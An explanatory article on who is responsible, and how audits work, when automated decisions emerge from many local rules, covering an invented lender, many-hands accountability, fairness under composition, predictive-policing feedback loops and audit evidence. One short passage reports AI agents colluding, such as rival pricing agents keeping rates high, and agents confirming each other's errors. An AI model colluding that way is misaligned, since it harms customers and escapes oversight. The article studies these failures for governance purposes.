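# Responsibility and auditability when automated decisions are spread across many local rules

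## What does it mean for a decision to have no single decision-maker?

Organisations use software to decide who gets a loan, which payments to block, which job applications reach a recruiter and which patients a hospital calls in first. Such a decision often results from a series of scores, cutoffs and queues that different people maintain, though people tend to speak of "the algorithm" as if a single program made it. This is awkward for law, auditing and ethics, which usually begin with the question of who decided.

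### A lender with four rules

An invented consumer lender will serve to fix the terms. It takes applications online and handles them in four steps.

1. Document check. An outside vendor's model reads photographs of payslips and identity cards. It marks an application "unverified" when its confidence in the documents falls below 0.90.
2. Fraud cutoff. The lender's fraud team runs a model that takes the vendor's mark as one input and scores each application between 0 and 1. The team refuses anything at 0.70 or above.
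3. Credit cutoff. The credit team runs another model, which takes in the fraud score along with income and payment history and estimates the chance of default. Above 8%, the team refuses.
4. Collections queue. Once loans are out, a second vendor's software ranks borrowers who have missed a payment by how much money a phone call is likely to recover. Staff call from the top of the list until the shift ends.

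Each owner tunes its step to its own target: forgeries caught, fraud losses, defaults, money recovered per hour of calling.

A courier applies for a loan and sends a blurred photograph of a payslip. The document model returns a confidence of 0.86, so the application is marked "unverified". The mark raises the fraud score from 0.55 to 0.68, which is still under the cutoff, so the application moves on. The credit model, which uses the fraud score as an input, puts the chance of default at 9%, and the lender refuses the loan. The courier would have got the loan with a sharper photograph. Nobody at the lender or at either vendor chose a policy of refusing honest applicants because their photographs were blurred.

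Each of the four steps is a *local rule*, which is a threshold, model or agent policy that acts only on the information and objective of its own step. A *threshold* is the number at which a score triggers an action, such as the 0.70 or the 8%. The courier's refusal is a *distributed decision*, an outcome that several local rules produce together and that no one party decides as a whole at any step.

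The lender also has a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs or settings. Borrowers near the bottom of the collections queue get a late call or none, and more of them default. Every quarter the credit team retrains its model on the latest defaults. The model then estimates a higher chance of default for new applicants who resemble those borrowers, partly because of the order in which another party's software queued the calls.

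People still made decisions that shaped the outcome. They chose every cutoff, someone signed both vendor contracts, and the head of lending could halt the whole process. But no single person or step assessed the courier's whole case and chose the outcome.

The lender is hypothetical, but its architecture is common. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes systems that combine a learned model with hand-written rules as the most common kind in production risk decisions, though it gives no count. In the paper's example, a payment scores 0.72 for fraud, below the review threshold of 0.75, so it passes and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator must then ask whether the model scored the payment correctly, whether 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of payment, and whether the interaction between score and threshold left a gap in the records.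 Data scientists own the model and another team owns the rules, so the last question may be neither team's responsibility.

### Causing, deserving blame, paying, answering

"Who is responsible for the courier's refusal?" is several questions in one, and they can have different answers.

*Causal responsibility* is the weakest sense of responsibility and means only that a party contributed to the outcome. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) repeat an example from the accountability scholar Dubnick. A bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers then meet and marry. The passenger is causally responsible for the marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it. The vendor's engineer who set the document threshold at 0.90 is responsible for the courier's outcome in roughly the same way.

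*Moral responsibility* asks more, namely that the party be a proper object of blame or praise. Most philosophical accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) sets out: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The engineer meets the causal condition. If no one told the vendor that the fraud team feeds the "unverified" mark into its own model, the engineer probably fails the knowledge condition. Suppose instead that the head of fraud had read a dozen complaints from couriers and left everything as it was. Blame now has somewhere to land. (Where no one at all meets the conditions, some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap; others deny that such gaps exist.)

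*Legal liability* concerns who must compensate for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes liable parties, who step forward to compensate, from accountable parties, who step forward to answer. Liability and accountability can each exist without the other. Under strict liability, a party must pay even when nobody has shown that it did anything wrong, so a lender could owe money although every employee behaved well. The head of fraud might also deserve blame in a country whose law gives the courier no claim.

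The standard definition of *accountability* comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator, audit office or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because some forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no power to punish but still get people redress. If there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information.

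If the lender publishes all its cutoffs on its website, it is transparent but not necessarily accountable. Bovens counts transparency only as a precondition for accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Someone who did nothing wrong can also be held accountable. For example, a chief executive who joined last month may have to answer to the regulator for a cutoff set before she arrived. Cooper and colleagues accept such cases, noting that a forum may choose whom to hold accountable based on their position in the hierarchy, ability to explain, or ability to pay.

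*Auditability* is the degree to which an examiner can establish what a system did, why, and whether it met a stated standard. It is a property of the system and its records, not a relation between people. The lender might keep perfect logs that no outsider has the power to demand. Or the regulator might summon the chief executive, who is willing to explain, and find that the document vendor deletes its confidence scores after thirty days. In the second case there is an actor, a forum and a threat of consequences, but no way to check the explanation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large groups of interacting AI agents, concludes that where decisions are distributed and no single agent may be fully responsible, auditability becomes a requirement for permitting consequential actions.

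### Many hands

This difficulty is older than machine learning. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called it the *problem of many hands*, a name still in use. So many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, both distort the notion of responsibility. He proposed to keep judging individuals by what they caused and what they could have avoided.

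The ordinary causal test is whether the outcome would have happened but for the person's act. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains that this test fails when two acts would each have sufficed. Suppose a second applicant has a fraud score of 0.74 and an estimated default risk of 11%, so that either the fraud cutoff or the credit cutoff alone would lead to refusal. By the but-for test, neither team caused the refusal. This is the bureaucrat's excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and Thompson points out that if it works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, until no one is responsible. He adopts a revised test from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. By that test, both teams caused the refusal.

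Ignorance and compulsion can excuse people by showing that they could not have helped what happened. Ignorance is no excuse when it is negligent, and the standard here is fairly demanding. Executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The lender's head of lending, for example, could be responsible for a mistake caused by a blurred payslip if a competent person in that job should expect trouble when one team's output becomes another team's input without anyone checking the handoff.

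Individual responsibility goes further than people in large organisations like to think. But Thompson concedes that even after every person has received a fair share of blame, the harm can still exceed the sum of their faults. His answer is to appoint people in advance to watch the organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, so that someone is responsible if this isn't done. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge mostly comes from friendly colleagues. Thompson also notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people.

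A forum that cannot wait for such reforms has to choose whom to hold to account, and Bovens describes four strategies. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top responsible, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their actual contribution. He finds the last the most morally adequate, but observes that courts and administrative bodies often pursue the organisation instead, because then they do not have to work out who did what. In the lender's case, a regulator can fine the company without learning whether the document check or the credit cutoff caused the harm. To judge the fraud team and the credit team separately, the regulator would need to know this, which requires an auditable system.

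A classic case in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any single person. The encyclopedia adds that this does not mean that no one was morally responsible, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

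### Four barriers, then and now

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the spread of computers was eroding accountability, and named four barriers as the cause. She drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. In 2022 she, Cooper and other colleagues restated the barriers for machine learning.

The problem of many hands is one barrier to accountability, because it makes it hard to tell whose actions caused a harm. Nissenbaum's 1996 account covered corporate departments, teams writing separate modules, other people's software and the hardware underneath. Machine learning adds ready-made models and a pipeline in which one group frames the problem, another picks and trains the model and a third monitors it in use. The lender's document vendor, for example, may have built its check on an image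 model that many people developed at a company that has never heard of the lender.

The barrier Nissenbaum called "bugs" makes fault hard to identify. Programmers used to say that bugs were inevitable, and by 1996 this could already look like an excuse. The excuse is harder to dismiss in machine learning, because even well-trained models make some errors. Practitioners usually distrust a model with 100% accuracy, since it has probably fitted its training data too closely and will do poorly on new cases. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they expected some misses.

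People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which played a causal part but intended nothing. In a newer version of the excuse, people blame the mathematics. They treat a 6% error rate as a fact about the machine, although somebody judged that 6% was good enough to deploy. Cooper and colleagues remark that a developer can alternate between two excuses, calling an error a bug when people won't accept the error rate as an explanation, and citing the error rate when they won't accept "bug".

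When a company owns a system but isn't liable for its results, being to blame for them no longer means having to answer for them. Technology companies claim strong property rights in their systems, while their licence terms disclaim responsibility for the results. Third-party providers also refuse access to independent auditors, citing trade secrecy. The lender's document vendor could do the same, and the regulator's inquiry would stop at its first step.

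These arguments are conceptual and illustrated with examples, and they do not measure how often any barrier stops an inquiry. There is some reason to think the barriers can be overcome. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed discriminatory models as buggy or mathematically unavoidable, but the field mostly set out to correct them. They also call tracing harm through a machine-learning pipeline an addressable technical challenge, which is a fairly hopeful prediction.

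*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) extends the many-hands diagnosis to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Responsibility, control and knowledge are divided among the participants, and none of them has a complete view of the risk. The paper's hardest case is the companies that make the tools agents use. These companies often fall outside every main category of the EU's AI Act.

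### Who can reach the whole

When no one decides the overall outcome, it matters a great deal whether anyone could change it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments of AI agents by this question in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government and published in August. They measure this by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

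Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can alter any of them. Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept a shared set of rules, but each runs its own agents and none has access to the whole system on its own. In *open environments*, agents interact with no central authority over them. Participants adopt any common rules voluntarily, and the sensible default is to distrust a stranger's agent. A system's tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy it, not on how capable its technology is. The available controls also differ by tier, and a single organisation holds steadily fewer of them from the first tier to the third.

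Reid and colleagues wrote for agents built on language models and do not claim that their scheme covers anything else, but the question carries over easily to scores and queues. The lender belongs under singular governance, although it uses two vendors, because the classification depends on who has authority over the system, not on who runs each part. The lender could immediately drop the "unverified" mark from the fraud model. The system therefore has no single decision-maker but does have a single governor, and the lender cannot claim that it had no control over how the document check connects to the fraud score.

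That would change if the lender joined an exchange in which rival lenders pool their fraud flags under agreed rules. Its refusals would then depend partly on flags that it could dispute but not correct. The situation would change again, perhaps without anyone at the lender noticing, once borrowers began using AI assistants to negotiate their repayments. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may classify a system as being under singular governance because it expects to deal with a human, when a customer's agent has already brought an outsider into the system.

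Reid and colleagues found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare in industry in mid-2026, although organisations had plenty of agents. Where a customer-service product did combine several, it usually passed the case from one to the next, with only one active at a time. The finding comes from consultations with a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, rather than from a survey, and the market is changing fast. Coding tools are one exception, because they already split a task among parallel worker agents. Another is that agents working for different people in the same company can interact through a shared document or calendar without anyone having connected them.

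## How can every local rule pass its check while the whole system fails?

Organisations mostly check automated decisions one part at a time. At the invented lender, the vendor tests the document model on forged payslips, the fraud team compares its scores with confirmed frauds, and the credit team measures how well its model predicts defaults. Even if every part passes, the lender as a whole may treat its applicants improperly. When a property holds for each part but not for the whole, the failure is called *non-compositionality*, and a few lines of algebra are enough to prove that it can happen.

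### Equal scores, unequal approvals

De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), who work in the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, give such a proof in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They imagine two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. People in one group have long credit histories. People in the other have "thin files", with few past loans or bills on record, so any estimate of their creditworthiness is less certain. Each of the lender's components estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

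cautious score = estimate − (penalty weight × uncertainty)

Each component approves every applicant whose cautious score reaches its cutoff. The local check tests whether two applicants with the same cautious score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision. Every component passes this check on every decision because it only compares the score with its cutoff.

The proof doesn't depend on particular numbers, but an invented example makes it easier to follow. Suppose the estimates in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The uncertainty is 0.30 for long histories and 0.65 for thin files, the penalty weight is 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.4. Multiplying the uncertainty by the weight gives a penalty of 0.09 for long histories and 0.195 for thin files. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.55, the one with a long history ends up at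 0.46 and gets the loan, while the one with a thin file ends up at 0.355 and doesn't.

| Penalty weight | Estimate needed, long history | Estimate needed, thin file | Approved, long history | Approved, thin file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.595 | 52% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 34% | 7% |

The check compares applicants after the penalty, so it misses the gap that the penalty creates between the two groups. If the lender also requires the groups' approval rates to be within five percentage points of each other, it breaks that requirement even though no component violates its own rule.

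This gap has little to do with having many parts. A lender with only one component would produce it too, and anyone who compared that component's approval rates by group would notice. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their result "deliberately modest". They prove that a sensible-looking local check can certify every component even when something is wrong with the lender's overall pattern of approvals, which is what fair-lending law applies to.

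Their simulation brings in many components and a common influence on all of them. It has 200 credit components, runs for 400 steps, and repeats 20 times with different random seeds. Each component's penalty weight starts at around 0.3 and changes in response to a loss figure for the whole loan portfolio. The researchers set the largest acceptable gap in approval rates at 0.05. Under local checks alone, the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.41, about eight times the limit, and the checks recorded no violations. (The cutoff and spread in the table above are invented, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

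The researchers then added *population-level monitoring*, which measures the joint outcomes of all components instead of checking each one separately. Whenever the gap passed the limit, a containment rule reduced the authority of the top tenth of components and applied a correction proportional to the excess. This held the gap at 0.052.

Both results depend heavily on the set-up. The researchers made the components grow more cautious by raising the penalty weight by a random amount, averaging 0.012, at each update, so the simulation gives no evidence that real credit models drift this way. The containment rule is also idealised, since it uses the true gap with no delay and no errors about who belongs to which group, and the simulation doesn't count the business lost. According to the paper, the sizes of the effects will not transfer to real lending. The mechanism is more believable than the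 figures because the table shows, without any simulation, that a lender that becomes more cautious towards everyone by the same rule can shut out one group much faster than the other.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

The objection about weak local checks does not apply to an older result, in which the parts meet the same standard that the whole fails. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a definition called individual fairness. For each task, such as filling a job, a distance measure specifies how different two people are. A procedure is fair if their chances of a good outcome never differ by more than that distance, so two equally qualified people must have equal chances.

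Suppose a technical jobs advertiser and a grocery delivery advertiser compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the jobs, so the jobs advertiser bids for each of them with a probability of 0.8. The grocery advertiser bids for Ana with a probability of 0.7 and for Beth with a probability of 0.2, which is fair by its own measure because Ana is much more likely to order groceries. When both advertisers bid, the grocery advertiser wins. Ana then sees the jobs advertisement with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and Beth with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

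These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general theorem. For any two tasks on which people differ at all, there are procedures that are fair on their own but unfair when they compete, whatever method the platform uses to pick a winner. Dwork and Ilvento doubt that such cases are contrived. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached people unevenly because other advertisers competed hard for the attention of certain groups.

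They also offer a remedy in which the platform picks one advertiser at random and lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Beth each see the jobs advertisement with a probability of 0.4. Neither advertiser has to change its procedure or know about the other. But somebody must control the slot, and it is empty more often. In Ana's case, it is empty 25% of the time instead of 6%.

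A system can also fail when its parts all do the same task and each passes its check. Dwork and Ilvento's example is college admissions, where a student mainly wants to get into at least one college. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in qualification, and every college admits the stronger with a probability of 0.3 and the weaker with a probability of 0.2. Each college is fair, since the difference in chances matches the difference in qualification. If both students apply to the same five colleges, the stronger gets in somewhere with a probability of 0.83 and the weaker with a probability of 0.67. That gap of 0.16 is larger than the difference in their qualifications justifies. With ten colleges the gap falls to 0.08, which is within the permitted 0.1, because both students are then very likely to get in somewhere. Whether these individually fair colleges form a fair system therefore depends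 on how many there are.

Often an applicant must meet several requirements. A student needs both a college place and enough financial aid to take it up, and the college judges academic merit by one measure and financial need by another. Dwork and Ilvento show that decisions that are fair separately can be unfair in combination, and that someone has to work out which measure should apply to the combined result.

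The order in which a company considers candidates can also make hiring unfair, even when it judges each one fairly. A company that interviews candidates one by one and stops once it has hired someone may favour those with friends on the staff, because they hear about the job first. Shuffling the candidates beforehand solves this if the company knows who all of them are. If someone else can manipulate the order in which candidates arrive, and the company doesn't know how many are coming, no fair procedure exists.

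Comparing outcomes for large groups instead of checking individual parts can also miss failures. For example, a seller of household goods might bid aggressively to advertise to new mothers. The jobs advertiser notices that it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for women generally. It now reaches as many women as men, so a comparison by sex shows no gap, but nearly all the additional women are without small children, and mothers still don't see the advertisement. The jobs advertiser may be unable to discover this, since the law may forbid it to collect data on who is a parent.

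A group comparison can also raise a false alarm. Suppose every member of one group has a 75% chance of acceptance, while half of another group has a 50% chance and the other half has a 100% chance. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice, independently, the average chance of at least one acceptance is 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second. This looks like a new disparity, although individuals' chances have moved closer together. Dwork and Ilvento add that unfair-looking parts can sometimes combine into a fair system, so testing parts in isolation cannot reliably show that the whole is unfair either.

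### Six types

Other properties besides fairness may also fail to carry over from the parts of a system to the whole. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish six types of this failure, or non-compositionality, which they think call for different controls. Their examples are a few words each, but the example of the invented lender can illustrate the types more fully.

- *Outcome non-compositionality.* Properties of the parts do not add up to the required property of the total. The thin-file approvals are an example.
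- *Interaction-induced non-compliance.* Strategic interaction changes what it pays each party to do. Two lenders' pricing agents, each told only to maximise its own lender's profit, might both keep interest rates high because the rival quickly matches every cut.
- *Shared-environment coupling.* The parts do not coordinate but respond to the same signal. Several lenders' models might read the same unemployment figure and stop lending in the same town in the same week, much as automated traders reacted to the same falling prices in the US "Flash Crash" of May 2010.
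- *Cross-agent information effects.* These come from shared memory, messages or stored data. A customer-service agent writes "possible fraud?" in a borrower's file as a guess, and a collections agent later treats it as a finding.
- *Control-plane non-compositionality.* Permissions that are valid one by one combine into something nobody authorised. One agent may change a customer's address and another may post a new bank card to the address on file. Between them, they can post a card to a stranger.
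- *Accountability non-compositionality.* No component or owner can explain or answer for the joint outcome. The vendor, the fraud team and the credit team each know one part of why the courier with the blurred payslip didn't get a loan.

The categories overlap. The lending simulation is a case of outcome non-compositionality, and the shared loss figure that drives it is a case of shared-environment coupling. The list also mixes causes, such as collusion, with results, such as an outcome that nobody can answer for. It is more useful as a checklist than as a theory. The formal proof covers only approval rates, and the evidence on collusion comes from other researchers' experiments with language models.

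These problems can arise even when one organisation owns the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute (2025), covers only AI agents that one organisation configures and deploys, and describes six ways a group of them can fail. Three are closely related to the types above. Agents built on similar models can all fail on the same input. Agents that should judge independently can confirm one another's errors, so their agreement is mistaken for evidence. And agents that each pursue a reasonable objective can together produce a worse result for the organisation that owns them. The report is a guide to identifying and analysing risks, and does not measure how often these failures happen.

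### A loop that feeds on its own records

A snapshot of the system would reveal the failures in the examples so far, but a feedback loop can produce a failure that appears only over time. Predictive policing is a standard example. Software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime is likely next, and the police patrol those places. PredPol, a well-known product of this kind, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. Every recorded crime temporarily raises the expected risk nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

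*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the process to one officer, two areas, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls that represents the crime records.

1. Put red balls in the urn for past recorded crimes in A, and black balls for those in B.
2. Each day, draw a ball at random and put it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, a black one to B.
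3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same colour. If not, add nothing.
4. Do the same the next day.

Each part of this model works correctly. The officer has no prejudice and finds crime in each area at its true rate, the records are accurate, and the forecast follows the records. The flaw is that the area without the officer adds nothing to the records that day.

Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. Patrols should then be split evenly, but their long-run split is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so two identical cities could end up with 90% and 20% of patrols in area A. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more heavily, the share going to A will probably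 stay within a few points of 60% for ever, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime.

Suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A split proportionate to those rates would send about 48% of patrols to A and 52% to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that, in the urn model, all patrols eventually go to B. The balls multiply rather like money at compound interest, with black balls growing at 11% and red balls at 10%, so the black share approaches 100% over time.

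That long run can be very long, though. The theorem gives only the direction of the drift, and a police department would also want to know its speed. With rates as close as these, the number of red balls grows roughly as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones, so the ratio of red to black halves only after the number of black balls has grown about 2,000-fold.

Real departments also record crimes that residents report, wherever officers are patrolling. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn and found that they weaken the loop without removing it. They tested the model on Oakland, California, using crime records and estimates of actual drug use from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. When patrols are split between the two areas with the most records, the estimates imply that the busier one should get 56.7%. With only officers' discoveries in the urn,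 it ended up with 100%. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives about 60%. Residents' reports therefore remove most of the error, but only if people in both areas report crime at its true rate.

The researchers also found a way to repair the data on discovered crimes. If the police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the department should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that officers patrol an area and a crime they discover there is kept is then the same for both, 0.9 × 0.1 in A and 0.1 × 0.9 in B, so the records again reflect crime rather than patrols. The forecasting software doesn't have to change. In simulations of PredPol on the Oakland data without the repair, patrol shares varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. With the repair, they were still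 noisy but fluctuated around that level. Ensign and colleagues warn that the repair may fail if reports don't track true crime.

### Does the loop occur in practice?

Developers of the software replied that the critics had modelled the wrong thing. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) describe the two main replies in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*. PredPol said it used no arrests or drug offences, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said their data came from victims' reports. The developers also argued that patrols are meant to deter crime. If a patrol prevents burglaries, fewer are recorded in the area and the forecast leads police to send fewer officers next time, the opposite of a runaway feedback loop.

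Some field evidence supports deterrence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a controlled experiment in Pittsburgh, forecast serious offences, whose reporting depends less on police presence than that of other crimes. According to Akpinar and colleagues' summary, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, and some 20,000 patrols led to only four arrests, so a feedback loop driven by arrests would have had almost no data. But a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that predictions reduced crime. Some of the more favourable evidence also comes from interested parties. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that a positive 2015 study of trials in Los Angeles and Kent had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol.

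The main empirical reply on race is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which uses the Los Angeles trial. Officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 small boxes to patrol. Either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, drew the map, and the officers didn't know which. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, but recorded crime there was also higher, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

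This is useful evidence, but on a narrower question than the one the urn raises. The trial compared an algorithm with analysts who were also looking for hot spots, so both may have sent officers to the same neighbourhoods for the same historical reasons. Each division alternated between the two kinds of map from day to day, so a bias that accumulates over months would be hard to see. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were already biased, and that their result applies only to forecasts of reported burglary, car theft and theft from cars. They would be pessimistic about software that used arrests or offences that police pursue at their discretion. Akpinar and colleagues describe Brantingham's group as affiliated with PredPol.

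A simulation of crime in Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues casts doubt on the claim that victims' reports are a safe input. They based it on a survey of about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They trained the forecasting models only on simulated victims' reports, with no arrest data. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting to districts with moderate or high crime and more reporting. Some places would therefore get too many patrols and others too few, even without a feedback loop. The bias comes from victims' reports, the same kind of data that the urn model used to limit its feedback loop.

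*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures the effects of patrols in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which moved the boxes marked for patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare places that got patrols with similar places that would have got them without the change. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, while reported traffic incidents seem to have increased. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crime because arrests of white people fell. They also widened for traffic incidents, more likely because arrests of Black people rose, though the evidence there is weaker.

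Jabri's results suggest that both sides described a real loop. For burglary or robbery, patrols lower the count that later forecasts use, so the loop tends to correct itself, as the developers said. For traffic offences, which officers mostly find by looking for them, patrols raise the count and the loop can keep reinforcing itself. The choice of which crimes to include, which can look like a technical setting, determines which loop a city gets.

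*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated PredPol and two versions of hot-spot mapping, the simpler method PredPol was meant to replace, using 300 days of Baltimore crime records. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol was more accurate and fairer on average in most settings, but its bias usually grew faster, so the ranking might reverse in a longer run. Unlike the steady growth in the urn model, bias in the simulation sometimes faded when the pattern of crime changed and then grew again.

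The direction of the bias depended on which crime records Semsar and colleagues fed into PredPol. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the data covered only aggravated assaults, but towards white ones in most settings when it covered all recorded crime. Two auditors testing the same software on different records could therefore have reported opposite biases. The simulation treats recorded crime as if it were all crime, applies one reporting rate to the whole city and assumes that patrols don't deter crime, so it leaves out the effects that Akpinar and Jabri found to matter.

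## Why is a system of many local rules harder to audit?

Suppose a small lender has one rule, to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. An auditor knows what to examine and can compare it with a standard, such as a legal limit on discrimination. The auditor can use past applications to work out who would have got a loan if the limit had been 45%, then send the findings to the lender, who has to respond. An audit needs a clearly defined thing to examine, a standard, evidence, a way to test alternatives, and someone who must answer for the result. All five are harder to get from a lender with four rules.

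It is hard to tell where that lender's decision process ends. The collections queue grants no loans, but through the feedback loop it affects who gets one later. An auditor who leaves out the queue will miss this effect, but including it may mean including the document vendor's suppliers too. Auditors often start from someone else's list. New York City, for example, relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A cutoff in a spreadsheet may be left off such a list because nobody thinks of it as AI.

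Each team at the lender has a standard for its own step, but nobody has written down how many honest applicants the lender may refuse because of blurred photographs. An auditor who wants to know whether the courier would have got the loan with a document cutoff of 0.85 must also rerun the fraud and credit models. Each team can truthfully respond to the audit's findings by saying that its own step works. The head of lending could be made responsible for all four steps, but when the steps belong to separate companies, there may be nobody with authority over all of them.

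### No single event to record

Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that a record of an automated decision should contain:

- the information available at the time
- the rule or model version that processed it
- the thresholds that separated one outcome from another
- signs of the decision's quality, such as a confidence score
- any intervention by a person or referral to a higher authority
- the time and order of events, with protection against tampering.

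A company may keep enough data to replay a decision and get the same answer but still be unable to judge whether the decision was appropriate. To judge that, it also needs to know whether the right information was available and whether the model suited the task.

The list depends on there being a decision to record. At the lender, the credit team's log shows that an application was refused at a particular time because 9% is above 8%. The confidence of 0.86 that led to the refusal is in another company's log. An auditor can connect the two records if both companies have kept their logs and used the same application number in them.

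AI agents can make auditing much harder. In the systems Solozobov considers, one agent splits a task among others, which may delegate parts of it again and call outside software, and the first agent combines the results. The decision comes from the whole chain, so there is no single point at which to record it. Logs may record that an agent changed a customer's account but not what entitled it to do so. This argument covers groups of language-model agents that delegate freely, but a single agent with a fixed set of tools may have an identifiable decision point.

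Errors can go unnoticed even when records are complete. Solozobov describes a payment that is approved with a fraud score of 0.62 because some of the data is out of date. Current data would have given 0.85. A customer whose payment is wrongly blocked might complain and create a case file, but a wrongly approved payment leaves a record that looks just like a correct one. To discover the error, an auditor would need to know that the payment turned out to be fraudulent and have the data that the model should have received. Wrong refusals can be just as hard to detect when people have no practical way to appeal.

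### Settings that interact

Testing alternatives quickly becomes a problem of numbers. Suppose the lender has grown to 12 thresholds and each has five plausible settings.

| What the auditor covers | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Each setting of each threshold, one at a time | 12 × 5 | 60 |
| Every pair of settings for every two thresholds | 66 × 25 | 1,650 |
| Every combination of all 12 | 5¹² | 244,140,625 |

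At one test per second, the full set would take nearly eight years, and each test really means running a whole batch of applications.

The courier's case shows why the 60 tests aren't enough. Suppose the lender starts with a document cutoff of 0.85 and a credit cutoff of 10%. If it raises only the document cutoff, to 0.90, the document check rejects the courier's payslip and the estimated default risk rises to 9%, but the lender still approves the courier because 9% is under the credit cutoff. If it lowers only the credit cutoff, to 8%, it also approves the courier, because the document check accepts the payslip and the estimated risk stays below 8%. The lender refuses the courier only if it makes both changes. An auditor who tried each change separately would conclude that both were harmless.

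Testing all 1,650 pairs of settings is much less work than the table suggests, because each run of the system sets all 12 thresholds and so covers 66 pairs at once. The auditor needs at least 25 runs (1,650 divided by 66), and a few dozen well-chosen runs are enough.

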